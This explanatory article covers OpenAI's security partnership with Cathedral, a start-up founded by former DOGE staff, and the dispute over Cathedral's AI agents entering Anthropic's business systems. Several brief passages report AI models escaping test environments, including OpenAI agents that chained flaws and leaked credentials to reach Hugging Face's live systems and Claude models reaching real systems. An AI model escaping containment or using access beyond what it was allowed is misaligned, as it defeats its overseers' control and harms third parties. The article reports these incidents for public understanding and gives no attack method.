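# Reactions to OpenAI's use of former DOGE staff for security work

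## Cathedral, its founders and DOGE

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that a security start-up called Cathedral would help it look for weaknesses in its systems. Four former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk in President Trump's second term, had founded Cathedral earlier that year. A week before the announcement, the firm had become known for getting into business systems at Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models. Some coverage put both events in one headline, including *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) on the technology site Gizmodo.

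### DOGE

Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order renamed an existing White House technology office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service, and placed inside it a temporary organisation due to end on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was never a cabinet department. Federal agencies also had to take in DOGE teams of at least four people, typically including an engineer and a lawyer. DOGE's stated job was to modernise government technology and raise productivity, but its staff also cancelled contracts and helped carry out mass layoffs. The order told agencies to open their unclassified records and computer systems to the renamed service as far as the law allowed, so outsiders with a few weeks in government could claim access to procurement and personnel systems.

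It was never quite clear who ran DOGE. Trump said Musk did, but the White House denied that Musk was making the decisions and named Amy Gleason as acting administrator. Musk left Washington at the end of May 2025.

ProPublica compiled a large public list of DOGE staff and found mostly men in their twenties and thirties, the majority with no government experience, which is unusual for a federal body. Recruitment had started before the inauguration. In December 2024 Fortune (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was suggesting candidates and offering people from his own circle, though he held no formal role. Andreessen now sits on Cathedral's board. His connection with DOGE is older than the company, but that doesn't mean he picked any of Cathedral's founders for DOGE.

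The Reuters reporter Jeans writes in *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation* that more than 250,000 people left the federal workforce during the firings and cost-cutting of 2025. Wright writes that DOGE pushed that many people out of their jobs, but Jeans's looser wording is safer. The Internal Revenue Service's cut of about 25,000 staff, for instance, included buyouts, early retirements and ordinary attrition as well as layoffs. In *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, Mion (2026) contrasts the $215 billion DOGE said it saved with its much larger original goals. Musk had spoken in October 2024 of cutting at least $2 trillion, and outside experts disputed DOGE's savings figures throughout.

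DOGE has two end dates, and accounts of the founders' careers sometimes confuse them. The order set its formal end for 4 July 2026, but Williams (2026), in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, notes that it had already shut down late in 2025. Some of the teams inside agencies carried on after that. In the spring of 2026 a senior Pentagon official told WIRED that the department's DOGE team was still at work, in an article that survives as The Jackpot's *Where the DOGE Operatives Are Now*. One of Cathedral's founders had been on that team.

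### The four founders

Gavin Kliger, now Cathedral's chief executive, graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020 and spent five years at Databricks, a data-software company, before entering government with DOGE in January 2025. His title was senior adviser at the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency, but DOGE sent him to several other agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Agriculture and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

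His last government post was chief data officer at the Pentagon. Kliger's LinkedIn page, which Wright cites, dates the job from December 2025 to April 2026, but the Pentagon announced the appointment only on 6 March 2026, the date of DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026). Kliger joined the Pentagon's DOGE team in December, and the LinkedIn entry probably combines the two jobs. On 4 March, two days before the announcement, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, copied him on an email to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a possible agreement, as The Jackpot recounts. An official biography, *Gavin Kliger*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), gives him the title and lists the Office of Personnel Management as his previous post, but has no dates.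 December to April fairly describes his time at the Pentagon, but he was the announced chief data officer for less than two months of it.

The job was short, but it put him close to the industry that Cathedral now works with. According to DefenseScoop, he was in charge of the Pentagon's adoption of AI, including work with the laboratories that build the most advanced models. He was appointed days after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, its formal term for a supplier it considers unsafe to depend on. Anthropic had refused to allow unlimited military use of Claude, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Several people familiar with the matter told Jeans that Kliger was involved in the legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. When Cathedral later tested Anthropic's defences, Kliger, its chief executive, had recently been on the other side of a dispute with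 the company.

Luke Farritor already had some fame when he joined DOGE, as a member of the team that won $700,000 in the Vesuvius Challenge by using AI to decipher a papyrus scroll charred in a volcanic eruption. He had been an intern at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and in 2024 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who want to build something instead of attending university. At DOGE he oversaw cost cutting at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing. He was 23 in July 2025, when Longreads (2025) recommended a long magazine profile of him.

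Marko Elez had worked at Musk's SpaceX, social network X and AI developer xAI before DOGE placed him at the Treasury Department. He resigned in February 2025 after the Wall Street Journal linked him to racist posts on a pseudonymous account. DOGE took him back after Trump and Vice President JD Vance spoke up for him. Jeans adds that Elez's access to highly sensitive Treasury material had worried a judge.

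Much less information is available about Jack Stein. MacColl and Varnham O'Regan describe him in *Ex-DOGE Engineers Raise $130 Million for AI Security Startup* as one of three former DOGE engineers behind the company. Neither Jeans nor Wright gives an agency, a title or dates for him, and Wright found many LinkedIn profiles under the name but could not connect any of them to Cathedral. Any general statement about what "the founders" did or saw in government therefore relies on the records of at most three people, and Kliger's is by far the fullest.

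### What Cathedral is

MacColl and Varnham O'Regan first reported that Kliger, Farritor and Stein were raising $130 million for a company that would use AI to secure government systems against national security threats. On 22 July 2026, Jeans identified the company as Cathedral, named a fourth founder, and reported that it had closed a $160 million round at a valuation of $1.4 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, as valuations often do, the investors bought a little over a tenth of a company that was months old.

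Jeans also described the mission differently, reporting that Cathedral planned to win government contracts for offensive and defensive AI-driven cyber operations against adversaries such as China. Offensive work means breaking into an opponent's systems to spy on them or disrupt them, while defensive work means finding and fixing weaknesses in one's own. Both rely on much the same skill of finding a way into a system, so a firm that trains AI agents to do this for the military could offer the same agents to companies that want their defences tested. The partnership with OpenAI is consistent with the reported mission but doesn't confirm it. Jeans's sources also said that Cathedral wanted to buy a data centre, or find a partner with one, to reserve computing power for these operations.

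The military part of the story comes from two unnamed sources, and Cathedral declined to comment. Other outlets carried the story, including Constantin (2026) in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* and ExecutiveBiz in *Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation*, but these two rely on Reuters for the funding news and should not count as separate confirmation. Cathedral has published almost nothing. Wright found a website with the company's name in white on a black screen, and an X account with no posts and the one-line description "Securing critical American infrastructure." That description suggests defensive work but doesn't rule out offensive work.

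Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, two prominent Silicon Valley venture capital firms, led Cathedral's funding round, and each took a seat on the board. In *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Yildirim (2026) identifies the two board members as Marc Andreessen and Sequoia's Shaun Maguire, and calls both allies of Trump. This was Andreessen Horowitz's second such investment in two months. In June, it led a round for Special, another start-up from a DOGE team, which hopes to bring DOGE-style cost cutting to private companies.

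Jeans does not report whether either firm also owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. A firm invested in both Cathedral and OpenAI would have a stake in both sides of the partnership, and one invested in Anthropic would have backed the company whose systems Cathedral entered. The funding reports alone neither support nor rule out the suggestion that shared investors brought OpenAI and Cathedral together.

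The company's political connections are both a selling point and a risk. Jeans writes that the founding team has deep ties to the administration and to national security officials, and one source thought the company could win major government contracts. Jeans also warned that it could face scrutiny over such contracts if Democrats won back the House or the Senate in November.

### Bug bounties, scope and security sprints

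Much of the argument over Cathedral is about what a company has agreed to let outsiders do to its systems. Breaking into somebody's computers without permission is normally a crime, even for a researcher with good intentions. Companies usually give permission through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a security flaw and reports it under the published rules. They generally also promise not to take legal action against that person for having looked. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and in November 2026 to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

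The scope is the part of the rules that covers which systems people may test and how. A researcher might be allowed to attack a company's public website but not to trick its employees into giving up passwords, or to prove that a system can be broken into but not to enter it. Work outside these limits is "out of scope". It may still uncover a real and serious flaw, so a company can be grateful for the finding and angry about the method. Wright reports that Anthropic's security lead, Logan Graham, described Cathedral's test as "out of scope".

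Cathedral got into Anthropic through third-party business software. Like other businesses, AI companies buy tools for sales records, payroll and staff chat from other firms and connect them to their own systems. A flaw in one of these tools can expose whatever the company keeps there, however well the company has built everything else. Bounty rules often exclude such tools because a company cannot simply invite researchers to attack another firm's product, but real attackers are not bound by those rules. The test may therefore have been, to some extent, both a breach of the rules and a realistic imitation of an attack.

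In a security sprint, a company briefly moves many of its staff onto finding and fixing weaknesses in its own systems, sometimes with outside help. OpenAI described the work with Cathedral as part of its "next internal security sprint", with Cathedral's researchers using OpenAI's models alongside OpenAI's own teams. Unlike a bug bounty, where outsiders turn up unannounced and rely on general rules, a sprint lets the company choose the outsiders and decide beforehand what they may touch and who will monitor them. An objection to Cathedral's conduct under Anthropic's bounty therefore does not automatically apply to its work for OpenAI, though it may bear on whether OpenAI chose well.

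### Timeline, July to November 2026

- 4 July: DOGE reaches the end date in Trump's executive order.
- 22 July: Reuters reveals Cathedral's name, its funding and its reported military mission.
- 18 September: The Guardian reports on an "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts.
- Late October: Researchers using an OpenAI model find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and governments take sites offline.
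- 26 October: The Washington Post reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems.
- 2 November: OpenAI announces its next security sprint and the partnership with Cathedral.
- 3 November: Gizmodo reports the partnership under a headline saying that OpenAI "hires" the DOGE alumni.
- 4 November: The trade site eSecurity Planet covers the sprint together with OpenAI's larger bug bounties.

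## What OpenAI and Cathedral said about the partnership

OpenAI describes Cathedral's part in the coming security sprint in a single sentence. The firm's researchers will work with OpenAI's models and teams, "challenge our defenses" and bring "differentiated expertise and approaches to finding weaknesses". OpenAI doesn't say whether the firm may also bring the AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) that it used on Anthropic.

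The sprint had not started on 2 November. OpenAI wrote that it was "planning" the sprint and would bring in "new researchers and security partners", though Cathedral is the only partner it names there.

Gavin Kliger's statement in the same post is nearly all that Cathedral has said publicly about the partnership. Kliger praised OpenAI for "setting an important example" by working with outside security firms, and said every company should be thinking about how to use such tools. He expected the two companies to "find weaknesses, test fixes and strengthen this approach to continuous defense". Testing fixes is a slightly bigger job than the one in OpenAI's sentence, because a firm that does it also sees how OpenAI changes its systems in response to the weaknesses found. That may be reading too much into two words of a promotional quote.

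Neither OpenAI's sentence nor Kliger's statement mentions DOGE, the Pentagon or the test of Anthropic, so a reader who knew nothing else would take Cathedral for an ordinary security contractor.

### What the companies left out

The passage on Cathedral has almost none of the terms of the arrangement, and reporters did not fill the gaps. The open points include these:

- OpenAI gives no price, and doesn't say whether there is one. Cathedral might work for a fee, for access to OpenAI's models, for the publicity, or for some mix of these.
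- There is no start date, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) notes, and no length either.
- "Our platforms" could mean ChatGPT, the staff's internal tools, or the machines that hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.
- OpenAI reserves its most advanced hacking models for users it has approved. It doesn't say whether Cathedral will work with those or with the models that everyone else uses.
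- Nothing explains how OpenAI vetted Cathedral's researchers, who will supervise them, or what they may keep or publish afterwards.
- OpenAI calls them Cathedral's researchers, which suggests that they stay on Cathedral's payroll. It announced no appointments to its own staff.

Companies normally don't announce which systems they are about to test, or when, because that would help attackers. This explains why OpenAI didn't name systems or dates, but not why it left out pay and vetting, which it could have described in general terms at little risk.

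### The larger bug bounties

OpenAI announced bigger bug bounties in the same post, saying it was "more than quadrupling our rewards for critical findings". Wright wondered whether this referred to the March 2025 rise in the maximum reward, which OpenAI had already announced in *Security on the path to AGI*. The guess was reasonable because that rise was fivefold.

It was wrong, though, as OpenAI's companion post, *Rewarding defenders with bigger bug bounties*, shows. The increase mostly applies to ordinary rewards rather than the maximum, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI pays within a range for each level of severity, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The limit for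 an exceptional critical flaw is still $100,000 before bonuses, which can raise the total to $172,000.

OpenAI's short version is still a little imprecise, because an average across three severity levels doesn't show that rewards for critical flaws alone more than quadrupled.

OpenAI multiplies the basic reward for high-quality reports and pays more to researchers at the higher tiers of its five-tier loyalty programme. It is also applying the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and will pay the difference on bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days if they would have been higher under the new ranges. OpenAI's *Bug Bounty Program* records that rewards started at $200 when the company launched the scheme.

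OpenAI was asking strangers for help on the same day that it announced the partnership. This suggests it wanted more outside testing in general, though it may also have had other reasons for choosing Cathedral. These details don't show what Cathedral will earn or whether it can claim bounties for flaws it finds during the sprint.

### The earlier sprint

OpenAI had already run one sprint with its own staff. EconoTimes reports, based on the company's announcement, that 25% of OpenAI's product engineers took part. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes what is probably the same effort, in which more than 250 people from the company's security, research and applied teams covered more than 100 service areas after an internal "code red".

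The two figures are compatible. If about 250 people took part and all were product engineers, OpenAI would have had roughly 1,000 product engineers. Some participants came from security and research, so the true number is probably lower.

Reuters reported another version, from one unnamed person, in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which AsiaOne carried. In this version, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive overseeing product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's "production engineers" onto security infrastructure in August. Product engineers normally build features, while production engineers keep services running. But the fraction is the same in both accounts and Sottiaux works on products, so Reuters and OpenAI are probably talking about the same people, and "product" is probably the right word. If so, the Reuters account also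 dates the sprint to about August.

The work began with an inventory of OpenAI's systems. Codex, the company's coding agent, then sorted the reported flaws by severity. Agents tried to reproduce the flaws in isolated test environments and wrote the patches. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Over the whole effort, OpenAI classed 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in running software. It had to undo 0.53% of the fixes.

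OpenAI gives these percentages without the total number of findings, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 19.5% means twenty real flaws or two thousand. It admits that its early severity labels were too broad, and that follow-up checks showed some fixes its engineers had accepted into the code had not reached its live systems. Attackers could still exploit those flaws, even though they appeared to be fixed.

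In the first sprint, OpenAI's staff tested the company's systems with its own models. As outsiders, Cathedral's researchers will bring different habits and perhaps different techniques, but they will also use OpenAI's models. If those models tend to miss some kind of flaw, they may miss it again unless a human tester knows to look for it.

The choice of models also has a commercial side. OpenAI ends its account of the sprint by inviting readers to apply for its cyber models and customers to talk to their account teams. If an outside firm uses those models to find serious flaws in OpenAI's security, OpenAI becomes safer and the models get good publicity. Kliger's remark that every company should be thinking about these capabilities also suits Cathedral's business. These commercial interests don't rule out a real security need.

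### Hugging Face and Hacktron

OpenAI justified the new sprint by citing "recent incidents across the industry", in a passage that Wright quotes. The phrase understates the role of OpenAI, which had been at the centre of some of those incidents.

The best known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Earlier in 2026, during an evaluation of OpenAI's models, a group of AI agents got out of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's live systems. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains that the agents combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and account credentials leaked online. He concludes that every company has significant flaws hidden in its accumulated technical shortcuts, and that defenders must find them before attackers do.

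This is a good reason to test OpenAI's defences, because the agents had to get through some of them to get out, and an attacker with similar agents could look for a way in. It is a weaker reason for this partnership, because keeping a model inside its test environment is a different job from keeping intruders out of the company, and OpenAI has not said that Cathedral will work on containment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI appealed for cooperation after the incident, writing that "No company can do this alone". OpenAI addressed that appeal to the industry as a whole.

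In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, used Anthropic's Claude to enter OpenAI employees' accounts, CBS News reported. This seems to be the "ethical hack" that The Guardian covered on 18 September. It showed OpenAI that outsiders using a rival's model could find a way in that its own staff had not closed. If Cathedral may use only OpenAI's models in the new sprint, it cannot repeat this kind of test.

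On 6 November, four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI announced a separate collaboration with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had broken into OpenAI itself, and OpenAI responded by working with it. OpenAI may simply favour testers who have shown that they can get into an AI company. That preference could explain its interest in Cathedral without any role for rivalry with Anthropic or the founders' politics.

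The comparison is limited because OpenAI knew from its own systems what Hacktron could do, whereas Cathedral's best-known success was at another company. It is also a little odd that OpenAI announced the test of its links to third-party services with Hacktron, since Cathedral got into Anthropic through third-party software. OpenAI's descriptions are too brief to show whether Cathedral will work on something else or the two jobs overlap.

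### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

On 3 November, the day after the announcement, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) is the same Reuters story, so both versions rely on the same five people familiar with the matter.

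These people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

Their most concrete complaint was about the "monorepo", a single store that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its size and untidiness may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. The sources also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a workplace chat tool. EconoTimes highlights another complaint, that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of its internal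 model-testing environments. This looks like a serious omission after the Hugging Face incident, though the sources don't claim that a review would have prevented it.

Reuters opened its story with a more recent incident, OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers and charged him with planting it. Several former employees said they were not surprised. An AI-driven test of software would not find a microphone behind a television, so the kind of work OpenAI has described for Cathedral covers only part of what worried these people.

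One named critic, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His comment is an insider's view of the company's incentives rather than evidence of a particular lapse, but it agrees with what the unnamed sources said about management.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and hostile states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". The company told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also said that its internal tools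 are now reviewed regularly.

The word "now" matters because OpenAI was mostly describing its present arrangements, while the sources were mostly describing past ones, so both accounts can be true. In the quoted reply, Widmann doesn't deny that employees gave warnings or that leaders heard them.

The New York Times had published a related story on 29 September, which also ran as The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing. Executives told them the tests had to move ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The story also covers independent researchers who reported security flaws that OpenAI at first dismissed. Given this history, the larger bounties and the two partnerships look like a change of course, and they gave OpenAI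 something positive to cite while it was facing bad press. Reporters usually ask for comment before they publish, so OpenAI may well have known on 2 November that the Reuters story was coming, but there is no evidence that it timed its announcement to pre-empt the story.

### How far to trust the companies' own account

OpenAI's announcement is good evidence of what the company has publicly committed to. OpenAI published it and Kliger endorsed it, so there is no real doubt that the partnership exists or that Cathedral's researchers are due to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's admission that fixes hadn't reached its live systems also deserves some trust, because the company had little to gain by inventing it.

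Kliger's compliments to OpenAI tell us very little, because the start-up he runs was only months old and had just gained one of the best-known partners in the industry. The sprint's success rates are also hard to use as evidence, since OpenAI chose which figures to publish and no outsider has checked them.

The statements are weakest on why OpenAI picked Cathedral, which is the question most people asked. The Hugging Face incident, Hacktron's test and the staff warnings are enough to explain why OpenAI wanted outside testers, but not why it chose a firm this new over the many established ones. Its stated reason, "differentiated expertise", would fit almost any specialist. The Anthropic test, the founders' contacts in Washington or a good sales pitch may have influenced the choice. Settling that would require the contract or an account from someone involved in the decision.

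## The October test of Anthropic and the dispute over it

The test that made Cathedral well known became public on 26 October 2026, when the Washington Post reported on Cathedral's draft account of how its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic confirmed to the Post that the researchers had gained access, but disputed their methods and how much it mattered.

Most of what other outlets printed about the test comes from the Post article. Yildirim, writing the same day, credits the Post, as does Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives a longer account, also based on the Post, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Agreement among these accounts therefore adds little evidence to the Post's own reporting.

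Anthropic gave its side to the press but doesn't seem to have published its own account. Its *Security* page, which collects its posts on the subject, has none dated between 8 October and 2 December. Anthropic does sometimes write about embarrassing incidents. In July, it had published an account of three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and got into real systems.

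The record therefore consists mainly of claims by two companies with opposite interests, and each company's concessions deserve more trust than its boasts. Anthropic had no reason to invent a break-in, and Cathedral would have had strong reason to say so if it had reached the model weights.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | The agents found ways in after less than 12 hours | The researchers had already failed for several days to break into Anthropic's own software |
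| Permission | The researchers worked under the bug bounty and followed good research practice | The test was out of scope and broke the bounty's rules |
| Disclosure | Cathedral reported the flaws to Anthropic and to the software suppliers | Cathedral did not report everything it had done |
| Gravity | Every American company should take the result as a warning | The researchers reached a limited set of business systems, and Cathedral exaggerated what this meant for national security |

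### How the agents got in and what they reached

After the attempts on Anthropic's own software failed, Cathedral turned to commercial tools that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. The agents found exploitable weaknesses in those tools.

Customers often give such tools standing permission to read calendars, contact lists or internal chat, so an intruder who takes over a tool may be able to read them too. The published accounts don't describe Cathedral's technique, and Cathedral withheld the suppliers' names for security reasons.

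凤凰网 reported that Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, then turned it back on. This suggests that the fault did not lie only in how Anthropic had set up the tools, and that the suppliers' other customers may have had the same problem.

Cathedral reported that the agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic said the access covered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the model weights.

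The two descriptions are compatible, but they leave different impressions. Sales, human resources and IT sound like routine back-office work. 凤凰网 adds that the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models, which would probably interest a rival laboratory more. Such discussions can reveal something about how a company builds a model, even to someone without access to the weights. How much these messages revealed depends on what the staff had written and how many messages Cathedral could open, and neither company has made that public.

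### The 12-hour claim

As other outlets repeated the 12-hour figure, they applied it to different events. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reported that Cathedral took under 12 hours to identify flaws in the third-party software. Yildirim and 凤凰网 wrote that the agents took that long to find paths to sensitive information. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), the entry itself happened within the 12 hours, and Tangermann wrote that the access to the transcripts, pay details and messages did too.

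Spotting a flaw is a smaller achievement than reading somebody's Slack messages. The claim that the agents found paths is probably closest to what Cathedral wrote, because the two most detailed accounts of the draft agree on it. The difference may be small in practice, since the agents may have had to follow a path partway to confirm that it led anywhere.

Anthropic's "several days" doesn't contradict any of this. Suppose, for example, that Cathedral worked on Anthropic's own software from Monday to Thursday without success, then pointed its agents at the sales and office tools on Friday morning and found a way in by evening. It would then be true both that the agents needed less than 12 hours and that the whole attempt took several days. Yildirim's wording supports this reading, because she puts the failed attempts before the successful one.

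凤凰网 describes the 12 hours as time the agents had been running, and that could also be the total of several runs of a few hours each, spread over a longer period. If so, the 12 hours might even include some of the failures.

The twelve-hour figure understates how hard it was to break into Anthropic without prior knowledge, because an attacker who doesn't know where the weak spot is must also spend time on failed attempts. It is a better warning about the next attacker, who may already suspect the business tools and go straight to them. The most useful number for Anthropic's defenders would be how long they took to notice the first intrusion, which neither account gives.

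The figure is also weak evidence of how much the agents did by themselves. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and a short time credited to AI agents is good advertising for those tools. The reports don't mention how many agents ran at once or how closely people directed them.

### Whether Cathedral had permission

Cathedral tested Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty program, so it had some permission, but the companies disagree about how much. In the reply Wright reported, Anthropic's Logan Graham called the test "out of scope". If the rules excluded third-party tools, Cathedral had permission during its days of failed attempts but lost it at about the point when it began to succeed.

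Graham's phrase doesn't show which rule he meant. He may have meant the third-party software or something the researchers did once they were inside. The text of Anthropic's rules on the day Cathedral started would largely settle this.

Even Anthropic's consent might not have been enough, because the tools belonged to other companies. Cathedral said it told the suppliers about the flaws, as responsible researchers do after finding them, but none of the accounts mentions that it asked their permission before the test.

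According to 凤凰网, Cathedral says it followed best practice in security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. That doesn't answer Graham's complaint, which was about permission, since researchers can be careful and still go where the rules don't allow. Cathedral's claim may well be true, but only its records and Anthropic's logs could show how many files the researchers opened, and Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment.

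A person familiar with the matter said that Cathedral set out to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. Someone with that aim has a reason to look for the worst flaw anywhere, and may be less interested in the flaws that the rules cover. Nothing in the accounts of the test suggests a grudge, though some readers may suspect one because of Kliger's reported part in the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

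### What Cathedral disclosed

Cathedral said it reported its findings to Anthropic through the bounty programme earlier in October. 凤凰网's article first dates this disclosure to 29 October, which can't be right because the Post had published its story three days before. The article gives the earlier timing further down.

Anthropic complained that Cathedral's report was incomplete. Yildirim treats this omission as the breach of the rules, while 凤凰网 lists it alongside a more general complaint that Cathedral hadn't fully followed the rules. Given Graham's remark about scope, 凤凰网's version looks closer to Anthropic's position, which seems to be that Cathedral went outside the permitted scope and then left things out of its report.

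An incomplete report can do damage because a company needs to know everything a researcher touched to close each path and tell the researcher's traces from a real intruder's. If Cathedral left something out, Anthropic had to reconstruct it from its own logs. But the complaint, as reported, doesn't specify what was missing. Cathedral may have hidden an important step, or it may have left out routine scanning that it thought wasn't worth reporting.

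Anthropic's spokesperson told the Post, in remarks quoted by Tangermann, that the company's monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that it cut off access "the same day". The word "some" implies that other activity was not flagged. "The same day" could mean the day of the alert, in which case Anthropic's defences worked without outside help, or the day of Cathedral's report, in which case Anthropic reacted quickly once it was told.

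The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. That claim would be weak if it relied on the monitoring that had flagged only part of Cathedral's activity. Once Anthropic knew the route, though, it could search its old logs for others who had used it, which would provide much better evidence. Even a thorough search would not cover the suppliers' other customers.

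Anthropic told federal officials about the access. The suppliers had apparently fixed the software by the time the story spread, so attackers probably gained little from the publicity.

### How serious it was

Cathedral concluded from the test that there was a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around the country's most vulnerable technology. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software "should be a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic thought this conclusion was overblown.

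The companies are partly measuring different things. Anthropic counts what Cathedral's researchers reached, while Cathedral also considers what a hostile intruder might have done with the same opening. This is awkward for Cathedral because the more careful its researchers were, the earlier they would have stopped, and the less their test can show about how far an attacker would have got.

The Post asked Alex Stamos to review the report. Stamos is chief information security officer at Cognition, an AI coding company, and used to run the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. He said the researchers had found a significant problem. According to Crónica Viva, he called connecting third-party applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. 凤凰网 adds that he saw a failure in how Anthropic managed its outside suppliers and thought the company could have done better, even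 though the problem is hard.

Stamos agreed with Cathedral that the flaw was real and important, but he didn't treat it as unique to Anthropic. His reported remarks don't address the bounty rules. He relied on Cathedral's own document, and his employer sells AI coding tools, as Anthropic does. His is still the most useful outside opinion on the test, because he has the relevant expertise and put his name to it. Tangermann attributes a similar criticism to "experts", but the other accounts name only one, Stamos.

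Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had made a related complaint before the test became public. Among other things, Coxon criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software and objected to a private company launching such dangerous technology from its Slack. Coxon was not describing the flaws that Cathedral found, but the complaint shows that worry about Anthropic's business tools didn't start with Cathedral.

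A senior Trump administration official, whom the Post did not name, was the most alarmed. If "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the official said, the Chinese might not be far behind. According to 凤凰网, the official was shocked at how little time it took to get into a company whose technology the official likened to nuclear weapons material, and said Cathedral's report had been going around the government.

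Cathedral was more capable than the "kids" remark suggests. Its founders are young, but they had raised $160 million, and one of them had been the Pentagon's chief data officer. The worry about China doesn't depend on the founders being amateurs, because a large state's intelligence service has more people and money than any start-up and so can probably do whatever Cathedral can. Even a single attacker can now do a lot with AI agents. Yildirim mentions a recent campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used agents running on DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code to break into more than 100 business websites, out of more than 1,200 targets.

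The official's argument is weakest where it moves from business systems to the models. If the nuclear comparison fits anything at Anthropic, it fits the weights, and Cathedral did not reach them. A foreign intelligence service could perhaps use pay details and chat messages to choose employees to deceive or recruit, and so get closer to the weights. This is a real danger, but Cathedral's test, as reported, doesn't show that it would work.

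The official was not neutral either. The administration had barred Anthropic from federal systems earlier in the year, and the official said three federal agencies had contracts with Cathedral. That is a good reason to discount the official's tone, but the argument about China should be judged on its merits. The modest version of that argument, that a capable state could get into the same business systems, seems right.

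### Did Cathedral "hack" Anthropic?

Cathedral's researchers hacked Anthropic in the technical sense. They exploited software flaws to get into systems that held Anthropic's data, and Anthropic confirmed that they got in. A month earlier, journalists had also used "hacked" for the work of Hacktron, the small Indian firm that entered OpenAI employees' accounts, as in the CBS News headline *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that Hacktron's effort was part of a bug-hunting programme. The word doesn't imply a crime in this coverage.

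The evidence doesn't show that Cathedral's October test of Anthropic was a criminal attack, though many readers will assume it was. Cathedral worked under a bug bounty and reported its findings, and none of the accounts mentions extortion, a sale of data or legal action by Anthropic. The dispute over whether the test stayed within the bounty's scope leaves some doubt, because researchers who break a bounty's rules may lose its legal protection. Settling that would require the rules and a full record of what the researchers did.

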